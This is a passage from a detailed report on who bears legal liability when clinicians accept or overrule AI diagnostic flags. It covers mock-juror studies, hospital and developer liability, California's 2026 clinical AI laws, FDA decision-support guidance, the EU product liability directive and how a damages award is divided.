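| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The physicians' 6.07 corrects an apparent misprint, since the paper gives 60.07 on a seven-point scale.

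In 2020, Americans rated the same dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or not. Giving the standard dose raised ratings by only 0.68 points. They rated a physician who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice slightly above one who gave the usual dose against it, which is the opposite of what the Price, Gerke and Cohen scheme predicts.

The American ratings in 2023 were in the same order, so Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier study. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Both studies also excluded many people. In the later one, the researchers analyzed 1,202 of the 2,291 Americans who took part, after removing those who had not finished or had failed attention checks.

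Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as statistically equivalent, and conclude that fear of liability need not stop physicians from using AI. Their equivalence test was lenient because it allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation. For the Americans, that was about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point gap between the highest- and lowest-rated versions.

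The German physicians' ratings are relevant because independent experts appointed by the court often decide, in practice, whether a German doctor breached the standard of care. The physicians rated the fictional physician more favorably than lay people did, but still gave lower ratings when that physician disagreed with the AI. Whether the dose was standard had no statistically clear effect on their ratings, perhaps because only 248 physicians took part. They worked at four academic hospitals and may lack the courtroom experience of court-appointed experts.

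No comparable experiment with judges appears to have been published. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both studies, raised the possibility of testing judges or medical experts. This gap matters most for England, where judges normally decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

### Whether the hospital shares the blame

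The radiology experiments asked only about the radiologist, so participants had no way to blame the hospital or the developer. Shefali Patil of the University of Texas at Austin, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues argue that responsibility also shifts to the physician in practice. Their 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum describes physicians who must rely on tools they may not fully understand and still answer for the result. According to Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025), they call this a "no-win" position that worsens as the software becomes harder to explain. They want hospitals to provide training and feedback on when to trust a tool, and lawmakers to clarify who is responsible when a tool contributes to an injury.

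This is an argument about how hospitals and the law work, not an experiment, and the mock-juror results support only part of it. Participants penalised physicians for rejecting correct advice but were more forgiving of those who accepted advice that turned out to be wrong, so the two choices were not equally risky for physicians.

People can blame the clinician more without blaming the hospital less. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held a hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would complain or take legal action, when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. The reaction was weaker when physicians had worked interactively with the AI. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, people wanted to see physicians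 reviewing, interpreting and validating the output. A hospital therefore has its own reason to want evidence that the radiologist engaged with the AI's flag.

### What the experiments leave out

The participants in the *Nature Health* experiment read a definition of the duty of care but had no evidence of how many other radiologists would have seen the bleed. Experts would argue about this at a real trial. An expert who showed jurors a faint bleed and explained why most radiologists would miss it might change more minds than the workflow did.

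Real jurors also discuss the case, which could enlarge or reduce the differences. Suppose a court drew juries of 12 at random from people like these participants. Before discussion, at least seven jurors would favour the patient in about 94% of juries for the single-read version and 47% for the double-read version. The 22-point difference between individuals would become a much larger difference between verdicts if the initial majority usually prevailed, but it might shrink if a few well-informed jurors usually persuaded the others.

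Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, studied an older kind of decision support under conditions closer to a real trial. They sent 1,000 adults eligible for jury service a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial about possible appendicitis. In some versions, the physician had used the Alvarado score, which estimates the likelihood of appendicitis by adding up points for symptoms and test results. Mock jurors were harsher on physicians who used the score and then went against it. So the penalty for disagreeing probably doesn't come only from the use of short written vignettes or from current excitement about AI.

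Tobia and colleagues point out that the experiments still matter to claims that settle before trial, because each side negotiates with a likely verdict in mind. A defence lawyer who expects three in four jurors to favour the patient will advise a higher offer.

The results also provide little evidence about ordinary disagreements with AI, because in every version where the clinician rejected the AI's output, the AI was right and the patient was harmed. A radiologist who overrules a false flag does not injure anyone or get sued. In the stroke calculation, about nine in ten overruled flags were false.

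### The missing test of a written reason

None of these experiments varied whether the clinician had recorded a reason for disagreeing with the AI, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The stroke vignette does not mention a note. The 75% figure therefore cannot show how much of the radiologist's difficulty comes from not recording a reason.

Some experiments have tested related questions. In the double-read version, participants learned how the radiologist had worked but not the reason for the conclusion. A preprint by Choi, Kim and colleagues varied whether people received an explanation of how the AI had reached its output. According to CODEX (2026), a research digest from the University of California, San Francisco, 652 American and British adults read about a delayed diagnosis, and the explanations did not substantially change how accountable they held the physician.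 But these explanations covered the AI's reasoning, so the result does not show how an explanation of the clinician's own reasoning would affect their judgments.

Related evidence comes from obstetrics. *A Decision Aid May Offer Liability Protection for a Bad Obstetrical Outcome* (2018) describes mock trials about a woman who had attempted a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. The obstetrician was better protected from liability if the woman had used a decision aid, which sets out the patient's options, to choose between a vaginal birth and another caesarean. This suggests that jurors may value a visible decision process even when the outcome is bad. However, this woman took part in the decision, whereas the stroke patient had no say in how the radiologist read the scan.

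Researchers could run a simple, direct test with the single-read vignette. One group would see no note, another would see the note "AI flag considered, no bleed seen", and a third would see a note giving a specific reason, such as an old scar that might have triggered the flag. A fourth would read that same reason as testimony given after the injury. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65%, the study would need about 330 people per group, or 1,300 in all, roughly the size of the 2025 study.

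A note's effect on jurors is hard to predict. It might persuade them that the radiologist had taken the flag seriously. It might also hurt the defence by proving that the radiologist had seen the flag, and a specific reason would give the patient's expert something definite to attack. If jurors were as lenient towards an explanation given after the injury as towards a note made at the time, the note would help the defence less with a jury than lawyers might expect.

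### The incentive to defer or to order more tests

Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, thinks radiologists are already penalized too heavily for disagreeing with AI. In the Penn State release, he warns that the disagreement will count against a radiologist who turns out to be wrong. Physicians interviewed about psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* also feared legal liability when their own assessment did not match an AI recommendation. But one said that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

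Deferring to the AI is not always the safer choice, even for a clinician who thinks only about being sued. Tobia and colleagues note that the risk of liability depends on two things:

risk of liability = probability of harm × probability of liability if harm occurs

The experiment measured only how often jurors find against a physician after harm occurs, but her risk of liability also depends on how likely harm is. Suppose, with invented figures, that she puts the chance of harm at 30% if she follows the AI's advice and 10% if she rejects it. If harm occurs, a jury would find against her half the time for following the advice and three-quarters of the time for rejecting it. Her overall risk of being found liable is then 15% if she follows it and 7.5% if she rejects it. At these jury rates, rejecting the advice lowers her risk whenever it cuts the chance of harm by more than a third. Stremitzer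 likewise tells doctors to keep using their judgement, because rejecting advice they strongly believe is wrong could prevent harm.

The pressure to defer is therefore greatest when the clinician is unsure, which is also when an independent opinion would be most useful. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that AI mistakes can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made without AI. Fear of liability could make that more likely. A stroke patient who went without t-PA because of a false flag might sue too, but none of the radiology vignettes tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who made that mistake.

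Clinicians can also protect themselves by ordering another test. Baird warns that follow-up scans and procedures cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and raise healthcare costs for everyone. Whether the extra test is wasteful depends on the patient's risk. A quick further check may be what the patient needs after a doctor overrules a stroke flag, but an immediate biopsy for the patient with the thyroid nodule might mainly protect the doctor. The threat of a lawsuit pushes doctors towards more testing in both cases.

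## What the hospital and the developer owe under current law

The mock jurors could blame only the radiologist, but a real patient can also sue the hospital and the software's developer. The hospital may be liable for the radiologist's negligence, for its own, or for both. The developer may be liable if it sold defective software or was careless in making it. In the stroke case the software's flag was correct, so the patient would need to find another fault in it.

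### The hospital's liability for its staff

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its staff's negligence even if the employer was not at fault. If the hospital employs the radiologist, the patient has to prove only that the radiologist was negligent while doing the job. The hospital can't defend itself by showing that it recruited carefully, bought good software and trained everyone who used it.

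The patient may not need to identify the careless employee. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man entered an English hospital with two stiff fingers and left with four stiff fingers. He could not show which staff member had caused the injury, but the hospital was liable because it employed all of them. In the stroke case, the negligence might lie in the radiologist's reading or in the emergency physician's failure to ask about the flag. If the same hospital employs both doctors, it is liable for the negligence of either.

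A hospital is not normally vicariously liable for a contractor, such as a radiologist from an independent practice. Many states make an exception, called apparent agency, when the hospital presents the doctor as part of its own service and the patient reasonably believes it. Emergency patients have a good argument for the exception because they don't choose who reads their scans. A signed consent form explaining that the radiologists are independent can weaken that argument.

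In England, NHS indemnity means that the trust pays damages for negligence rather than the doctor. Trusts contribute to a common fund, the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, which NHS Resolution uses to settle claims. Government guidance from 1996 tells NHS bodies to accept full financial liability for their staff's negligence and not to recover the cost from the individual. The guidance covers locums as well as permanent staff. The stroke radiologist would therefore pay no damages, whatever the reason for overruling the flag.

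The indemnity does not cover private work or defending a doctor before the General Medical Council, which is why many NHS doctors also pay for membership of a defence organisation. It also may not cover a private company that reads a trust's scans overnight. The patient could still have a claim against the trust, because under English law a hospital sometimes owes a duty of care that it cannot pass to a contractor. The trust would then try to recover the money from the company or its insurer.

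### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can also be negligent as an organisation, even if none of its clinicians was. American lawyers call this corporate negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said a hospital has a duty to maintain safe and adequate equipment, select competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises there, and have rules that ensure good care. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem.

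English courts reach similar results through ordinary negligence. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, the authority ran its maternity service across two sites. A doctor took so long to reach a woman giving birth to twins that the second baby suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal found the authority liable for a system that could not reliably bring a doctor in time.

The same duties cover how a hospital chooses, configures, staffs and monitors software, although neither case involved any. The faults in this table are invented and were not part of the original stroke case.

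| Hospital's task | Possible fault | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | It bought the software without testing it on scans from its own machines | Purchasing papers and local test results |
| Configuring | It set the cut-off so low that half the flags were false, or showed the flag only in a list that radiologists could bypass | Settings, change records and a recreated screen |
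| Staffing | It left one radiologist to read every scan in a busy hospital overnight | Rotas and the number of scans per shift |
| Monitoring | It ignored a month of complaints about false flags | Helpdesk tickets, emails and committee minutes |

NHS organisations should have some of these records already. The NHS standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that deploys health software to assess the clinical risks, keep a log of hazards and name a clinician responsible for safety. If the trust listed "staff ignore flags because too many are false" as a hazard and did nothing about it, the log would be powerful evidence for the patient. A log with no such entry would also help the patient if the trust had never considered the possibility.

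When the patient sues the hospital or the developer, the missing rationale makes it harder to prove what caused the injury, a difficulty that does not arise when the patient sues the radiologist alone. If the radiologist never saw the flag because the hospital's screen hid it, the hospital's configuration was a cause of the injury. If the radiologist dismissed the flag after a month of false alarms, the cut-off and the lack of monitoring are more likely causes. If the radiologist took the flag seriously, studied the scan again and still missed the bleed, a better screen or cut-off might have changed nothing. The patient has to prove which of these happened, and the logs may be consistent with all three.

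Hospitals also have limited means of checking software they did not make. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. That is a fair point about the model's internal workings, but it is less persuasive about false alarms, which a hospital can count by comparing the software's flags with its own final reports.

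### California's law on independent judgement

California has put part of the hospital's duty into statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September 2026, and according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever clinical decision support (CDS) informs a patient's care.

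The law defines CDS as an AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The stroke flag is a classification that aids diagnosis, so it is CDS. Hospitals also may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

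An April draft, described in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), was stricter. It required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement before approving a decision. The final law protects only the ability to exercise that judgement. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the duty as ensuring that the provider "exercises" independent judgement, which is closer to the April draft than to the enacted wording.

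The law would do little for the stroke patient on those facts alone, because a radiologist who overruled a flag had some freedom to disagree with the software. It would help more if the hospital had left too little time to examine flagged scans, or had penalised radiologists who disagreed with the software. The kidney surgeon's patient could use the law if the hospital expected surgeons to operate whenever the software rated a mass as malignant. The new section does not require the clinician to record a reason.

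The section gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who violate it, and lets licensing boards seek an injunction when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. It does not set a fine for hospitals or expressly allow patients to sue. But California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, so a patient's lawyer would probably cite the section.

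In a statement quoted in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill's author, Assembly member Mia Bonta, cited a 2023 study that also shows the limits of this approach. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model, even though they were free to disagree with it. Preserving that freedom does not ensure that a clinician will notice the software's mistakes.

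A companion law, Senate Bill 503, takes effect on the same day and aims to reduce bias and unequal treatment. According to Holland & Knight, developers must give hospitals a statement of intended uses and foreseeable risks, with documentation on training data, performance and recommended monitoring. Hospitals must monitor the system's effects and act on problems they find or could reasonably foresee. The developer's documents could also show what a hospital knew about the system's weaknesses.

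Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, conclude that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will answer for how AI behaves in patient care. They are right about regulatory duties, but neither law specifies how a court should divide compensation. Assembly Bill 2575, which Newsom vetoed, came closer. It would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between their fault and the injury.

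The veto leaves that argument available in California. CalMatters notes that existing law already prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The maker of the kidney software therefore couldn't blame the software for acting on its own, but could blame the surgeon for not overriding it. The bill would have helped the stroke patient less, because the radiologist did override the output.

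The bill would also have protected workers from retaliation for following or rejecting clinical decision support. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, describes it in its *Bill Tracker* as barring action against a worker even when a patient is harmed. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected to the bill's standard of proof and doubted that the state's labor commissioner had the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

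### Product liability in the United States

Under product liability law, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product. Most US states recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A damaged copy of the software that behaved differently from the version the developer tested would have a manufacturing defect. A design is typically defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, and a warning is defective if it leaves out a danger that users needed to know about.

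The stroke patient would probably base a claim on the software's design and warnings. The developer could perhaps have made the software mark the suspicious area, which might have led the radiologist to the bleed. It could also have told hospitals how often a flag meant bleeding rather than an old scar. An expert would have to show that marking the area was technically feasible at the time and would have made the software safer overall, since a mark in the wrong place can distract the radiologist from the right place.

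A preliminary dispute is whether software is a product at all. American product liability law developed around physical goods, and an influential restatement of the law defines a product as tangible personal property, with some room for close analogies. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk score used in deciding whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, reasoning that its output was information and recommendations. That reasoning could also exclude a score predicting whether a patient will deteriorate.

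Other courts look at the complaint more closely. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot app continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, the stroke patient could challenge how the software displayed its result, but perhaps not the advice conveyed by the word "abnormal". A patient whose product liability claim fails can still sue the developer for negligence, but must then prove that the developer was careless.

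The learned intermediary doctrine could also defeat a claim that the developer failed to warn. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the physician rather than the patient. Courts developed it mainly for prescription drugs and extended it to medical devices. The stroke patient never saw the software, so warning the patient would not have helped. If the developer clearly told radiologists that the flag did not identify the type of abnormality, and that they should recheck any flagged scan before ruling out a bleed, the claim would probably fail.

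The doctrine does not protect a developer whose warning was inadequate or whose software was badly designed. It is unclear whom the developer must warn when the hospital buys the software but the radiologist uses it. A manual that stayed with the purchasing department might not count as an adequate warning.

Even if the warning was poor, the patient usually has to show that a better one would have changed what the physician did. That is hard to show when the physician recorded no reason for the decision. A warning that half the flags were false would have made no difference to a radiologist who never saw the flag, but it might have led one who took the flagged finding for an old scar to look again.

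### Sampson v. HeartWise

In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered a developer's liability for a missed heart condition in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (available on Justia). Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a Texas-based company.

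Clinic staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. The company's employees entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" and produced a report. The software labelled Joshua's heart ultrasound measurements "normal". One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report, but he testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Joshua died. Joshua's mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he was healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died from hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart condition.

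His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence, and also sued HeartWise and the clinic for fraud. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial.

On appeal, HeartWise relied on its licence, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded from this agreement that HeartWise had undertaken to provide the software, enter the measurements correctly and return the report, while the clinic's doctors had to interpret the results and make the diagnosis. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But HeartWise was responsible only for mistakes in data entry or in the software's rules, and Alicia had alleged neither.

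She had instead accused HeartWise of misreading the tests, failing to diagnose Joshua's condition and failing to refer him to a cardiologist, all of which were the doctors' tasks. Her experts did not support her case against the company. Her cardiology expert said the programme was built for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not made that claim in her complaint and no expert had testified to it. All nine justices agreed that the negligence claim against HeartWise failed.

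The court relied partly on the developer's licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors, and partly on missing allegations and evidence. It did not hold that such a clause always protects a developer, so the judgment is narrower than Bettelheim suggests in reporting that the developer escaped liability because of the licence. The court also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise because a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Joshua to take the tests. One justice disagreed because Joshua had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister. The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors because those defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss them.

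The ruling binds only Alabama courts, and it did not decide whether software is a product. The software in that case applied fixed screening rules to measurements that people had typed in, whereas the stroke software analyses the scan itself. A stroke patient could learn from the case by pleading a specific fault in the software, such as the unexplained flag, and by hiring an expert who can explain how a competent developer would have avoided it. Accusing the developer of missing the bleed would repeat Alicia Sampson's mistake and would also be factually wrong.

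### Which tools the FDA regulates

American regulation also depends on how much of the decision the clinician can really make. Federal law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current text, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, is not legally binding. To fall outside the definition, software must meet all four of these criteria:

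1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

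The stroke software fails the first criterion because it analyses a CT scan, so its maker can't avoid regulation by adding an explanation to the flag. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary, even if it suggests a single diagnosis, provided that this is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the remaining criteria. If the same software also analyses the image, it remains a device under FDA oversight.

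The fourth criterion matters because clinicians have some chance of catching an error if they can see the patient data, medical evidence and reasoning behind a recommendation. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers and clinicians, the FDA recommends that developers disclose information including the intended patients, the required inputs, how they developed and validated the software, and its known limitations. An output should also show when patient data is missing or unusual. The stroke radiologist saw only the word "abnormal" and so could review the scan but not the basis of the flag.

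Time pressure can defeat this safeguard, because a doctor with three minutes may have access to the explanation but no time to read it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA used to treat time-critical use as a problem under the third criterion and now considers it under the fourth. According to National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is. Covington expects little practical change because most time-critical tools will still count as devices. It also criticises the FDA for not explaining when a decision is time-critical.

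As a rough guide, the agency says in one example that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software remains subject to oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The score that led the emergency physician to discharge the patient with chest pain is closer to the 24-hour version.

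The model in the life-support case would be a device under the first criterion if it analysed continuous brain-wave recordings. It could be exempt if it used only the patient's age, diagnosis and individual test results, provided the doctor had the information and time to check the basis for its advice.

A developer's liability depends partly on whether its tool is legally a device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most imaging AI reaches the market by a different route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and patients can usually still sue over devices cleared this way. If a tool is exempt from device regulation, the developer can argue that the clinician was able to check the recommendation,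 and the patient can test that argument against what the screen showed.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software runs on a hospital computer or in the cloud. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring them under the new rules.

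The patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it continues to learn after sale. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

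A patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. In the stroke case, the patient might ask for the false alarm rate, test results on bleeds, earlier complaints and the developer's reasons for not showing a location. Courts may also require the developer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would have helped the New York patient who received 192 pages of apparent code.

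The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer does not disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. This could include missing the logging functions required by the AI Act, once those duties apply.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

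If the patient proves a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the patient has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would help the kidney patient considerably, because the software's rating was wrong. Even good software makes some mistakes, so a wrong rating doesn't prove a defect, but disclosure could reveal that the software failed far more often than the developer had claimed. The surgeon's negligence would not reduce what the developer owed the patient, although the developer could seek a contribution from the surgeon or hospital under national law.

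The stroke patient would struggle to prove whether and how an unexplained flag affected the radiologist's decision. The presumption for complex cases deals mainly with software that outsiders can't understand, whereas here nobody knows what the radiologist was thinking. The directive mentions technical complexity only as a particular example, so a court could accept other difficulties, but a developer would have a strong argument that a clinician's failure to record reasons should not count against its product.

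A hospital that only buys and uses the software is not normally liable under the directive, though it could be if it substantially modified the product. National negligence laws, such as the German rules on missing records, still govern claims against hospitals and clinicians. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in some of those claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal probably made no difference to the stroke patient, because the proposal's introduction excluded cases where AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision.

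The directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products as goods or electricity and leaves it unclear whether standalone software counts. The Law Commission began a review of product liability in 2025.

### What the contract can shift

A contract between the hospital and the developer can change who finally bears the loss. An indemnity clause requires one side to reimburse the other for certain claims, and a liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other. Caps often equal a year or two of fees, which may be a small fraction of the damages for a brain injury.

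The health lawyer Dan Silverboard, interviewed in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), says many contracts require a physician to sign off on the output and include broad disclaimers of liability. He thinks a developer could still be liable if its program were wholly deficient, for example because of biased or false training data. He advises healthcare providers to get the developer to promise to keep validating the software, test it for bias and report problems.

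In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026), a psychiatrist who has reviewed cases for the Texas Medical Board, gives "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions" as typical wording for a developer's disclaimer. In her view, such terms make clinicians liable as reviewers but don't give them the time, records and authority they need to review properly. She suggests reading each disclaimer as a list of checks that the developer expects the user to make.

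Her title overstates what a disclaimer can do. The stroke patient never agreed to the developer's terms, so the terms do not by themselves remove the patient's right to sue. In the EU, the directive bars producers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. An American court may still consider the terms when it decides what the developer undertook to do, as the Alabama court did with HeartWise's licence. Between the hospital and the developer, the terms can also determine who pays.

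The hospital should check whether any indemnity from the developer covers wrong outputs or only matters such as patent claims and data breaches. It should also check whether it has promised to indemnify the developer for claims arising from clinical use, since it could then have to pay for a defect it did not create. A developer may refuse to cover a hospital that ignored its instructions or delayed an update, which is reasonable if the contract clearly states what the hospital had to do.

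### Dividing a 4 million dollar award

Suppose a US court awards the stroke patient $4 million and assigns 50% of the fault to an independent radiologist, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. The radiologist's share would be $2 million, the hospital's $1.2 million and the developer's $0.8 million. These figures are invented and ignore legal costs, insurance limits and state caps on damages.

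If the court dismisses the developer and spreads its share in proportion to the remaining fault, the radiologist bears 50/80 of the award, or $2.5 million, and the hospital bears 30/80, or $1.5 million. The dismissal means the radiologist pays $500,000 more for the same reading.

If the hospital employs the radiologist, it is vicariously liable for the radiologist's share as well as its own. The radiologist is still legally liable, but the table is based on the assumption that the hospital or its insurer pays.

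| Situation (millions of dollars) | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radiologist, all three liable | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Independent radiologist, developer dismissed and its share spread | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Independent radiologist, developer dismissed and its share not spread | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Employed radiologist, all three liable | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
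| Employed radiologist, developer dismissed and its share spread | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

In some states, jurors can assign fault to someone who is not paying, and each remaining defendant owes only its own percentage. Under that rule, shown in the third row, the patient loses $800,000. Other states apply joint and several liability, so the patient can collect the whole award from any liable defendant. That defendant must then recover the others' shares from them.

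A contract can change these results again. Suppose the hospital employs the radiologist, pays the patient all $4 million and claims $0.8 million from the developer. If its contract with the developer caps that claim at $0.5 million, the hospital bears $3.5 million. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer for clinical claims, it may bear the full $4 million.

An English trust would be in a similar position to the hospital that employs its radiologist. It would pay the patient through the NHS scheme and could then ask a court to order a contribution from the developer, subject to their contract.

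The reason for overruling the flag therefore matters much more financially to some defendants than to others. If the radiologist is independent, evidence that shifts ten percentage points of fault from the radiologist to the hospital also shifts $400,000 in damages, so each has an incentive to explain the unrecorded reason in its own favour. If the hospital employs the radiologist, the same evidence shifts no money between them, and the hospital has less financial reason to blame the radiologist for a badly configured system.

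## Proposals for who should bear the loss

The possible divisions of the stroke patient's $4 million follow from current law, which many of the people affected want to change. Few countries offer a model to copy. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the European region had standards for who is liable when an AI system makes an error. The competing proposals would place the loss on the clinician who made the decision, on whoever had control and knowledge, on the hospital, or on a fund that pays without finding anyone at fault. The American Medical Association (AMA) also wants legal protection for physicians who disagree with AI.

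### The clinician who decides

One argument for holding the deciding clinician liable is that software analyses only the data it receives, while a doctor can also examine the patient, talk to the family and ask which risks the patient would accept. Another is that doctors would have an excuse for careless decisions if they could pass responsibility to a tool. A third is that an injured patient needs one identifiable person who must explain what happened, rather than several parties who blame each other.

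Some regulators and developers hold that clinicians should make the final decision and therefore bear the whole loss. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. HeartWise's licence similarly left final decisions to the clinic. The AMA agrees that physicians should decide, but not that they should bear the whole loss. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

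TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes an August 2026 opinion article in JAMA, which argues that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians at the cognitive parts of medicine, even those who use AI. The JAMA article's authors include the chief executive of Curai Health and the founder of a venture capital firm. Even if their prediction is right, someone would still have to compensate patients whom the AI injured.

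The person who answers for a decision need not be the one who pays the damages. The radiologist can explain the reading to the patient and face the medical board while a hospital or insurer pays. Making the radiologist pay alone could leave the patient worse off, because many American physicians carry insurance of only $1 million per claim, a quarter of the stroke award.

The argument about the whole patient also fits the stroke case badly. The radiologist saw only a scan and a short clinical request, much as the software did. The emergency physician examined the patient and ordered the t-PA, but relied on the report. A rule that makes "the deciding clinician" pay would have to specify whether that is the radiologist or the emergency physician.

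If nobody recorded why the radiologist overruled the flag, the patient would still have to prove that the reading was negligent. The radiologist would be the only possible source of compensation and would have a strong incentive to remember the night in their own favour.

### Liability sinks, crumple zones and responsibility gaps

A liability sink is a person who absorbs liability for a system's errors without having had real control over them. Lawton and colleagues take the name from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They describe a clinician who can only accept a system's recommendation or replace it with her own decision. For example, software might recommend insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. If the patient is harmed,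 she is still the easiest person to sue.

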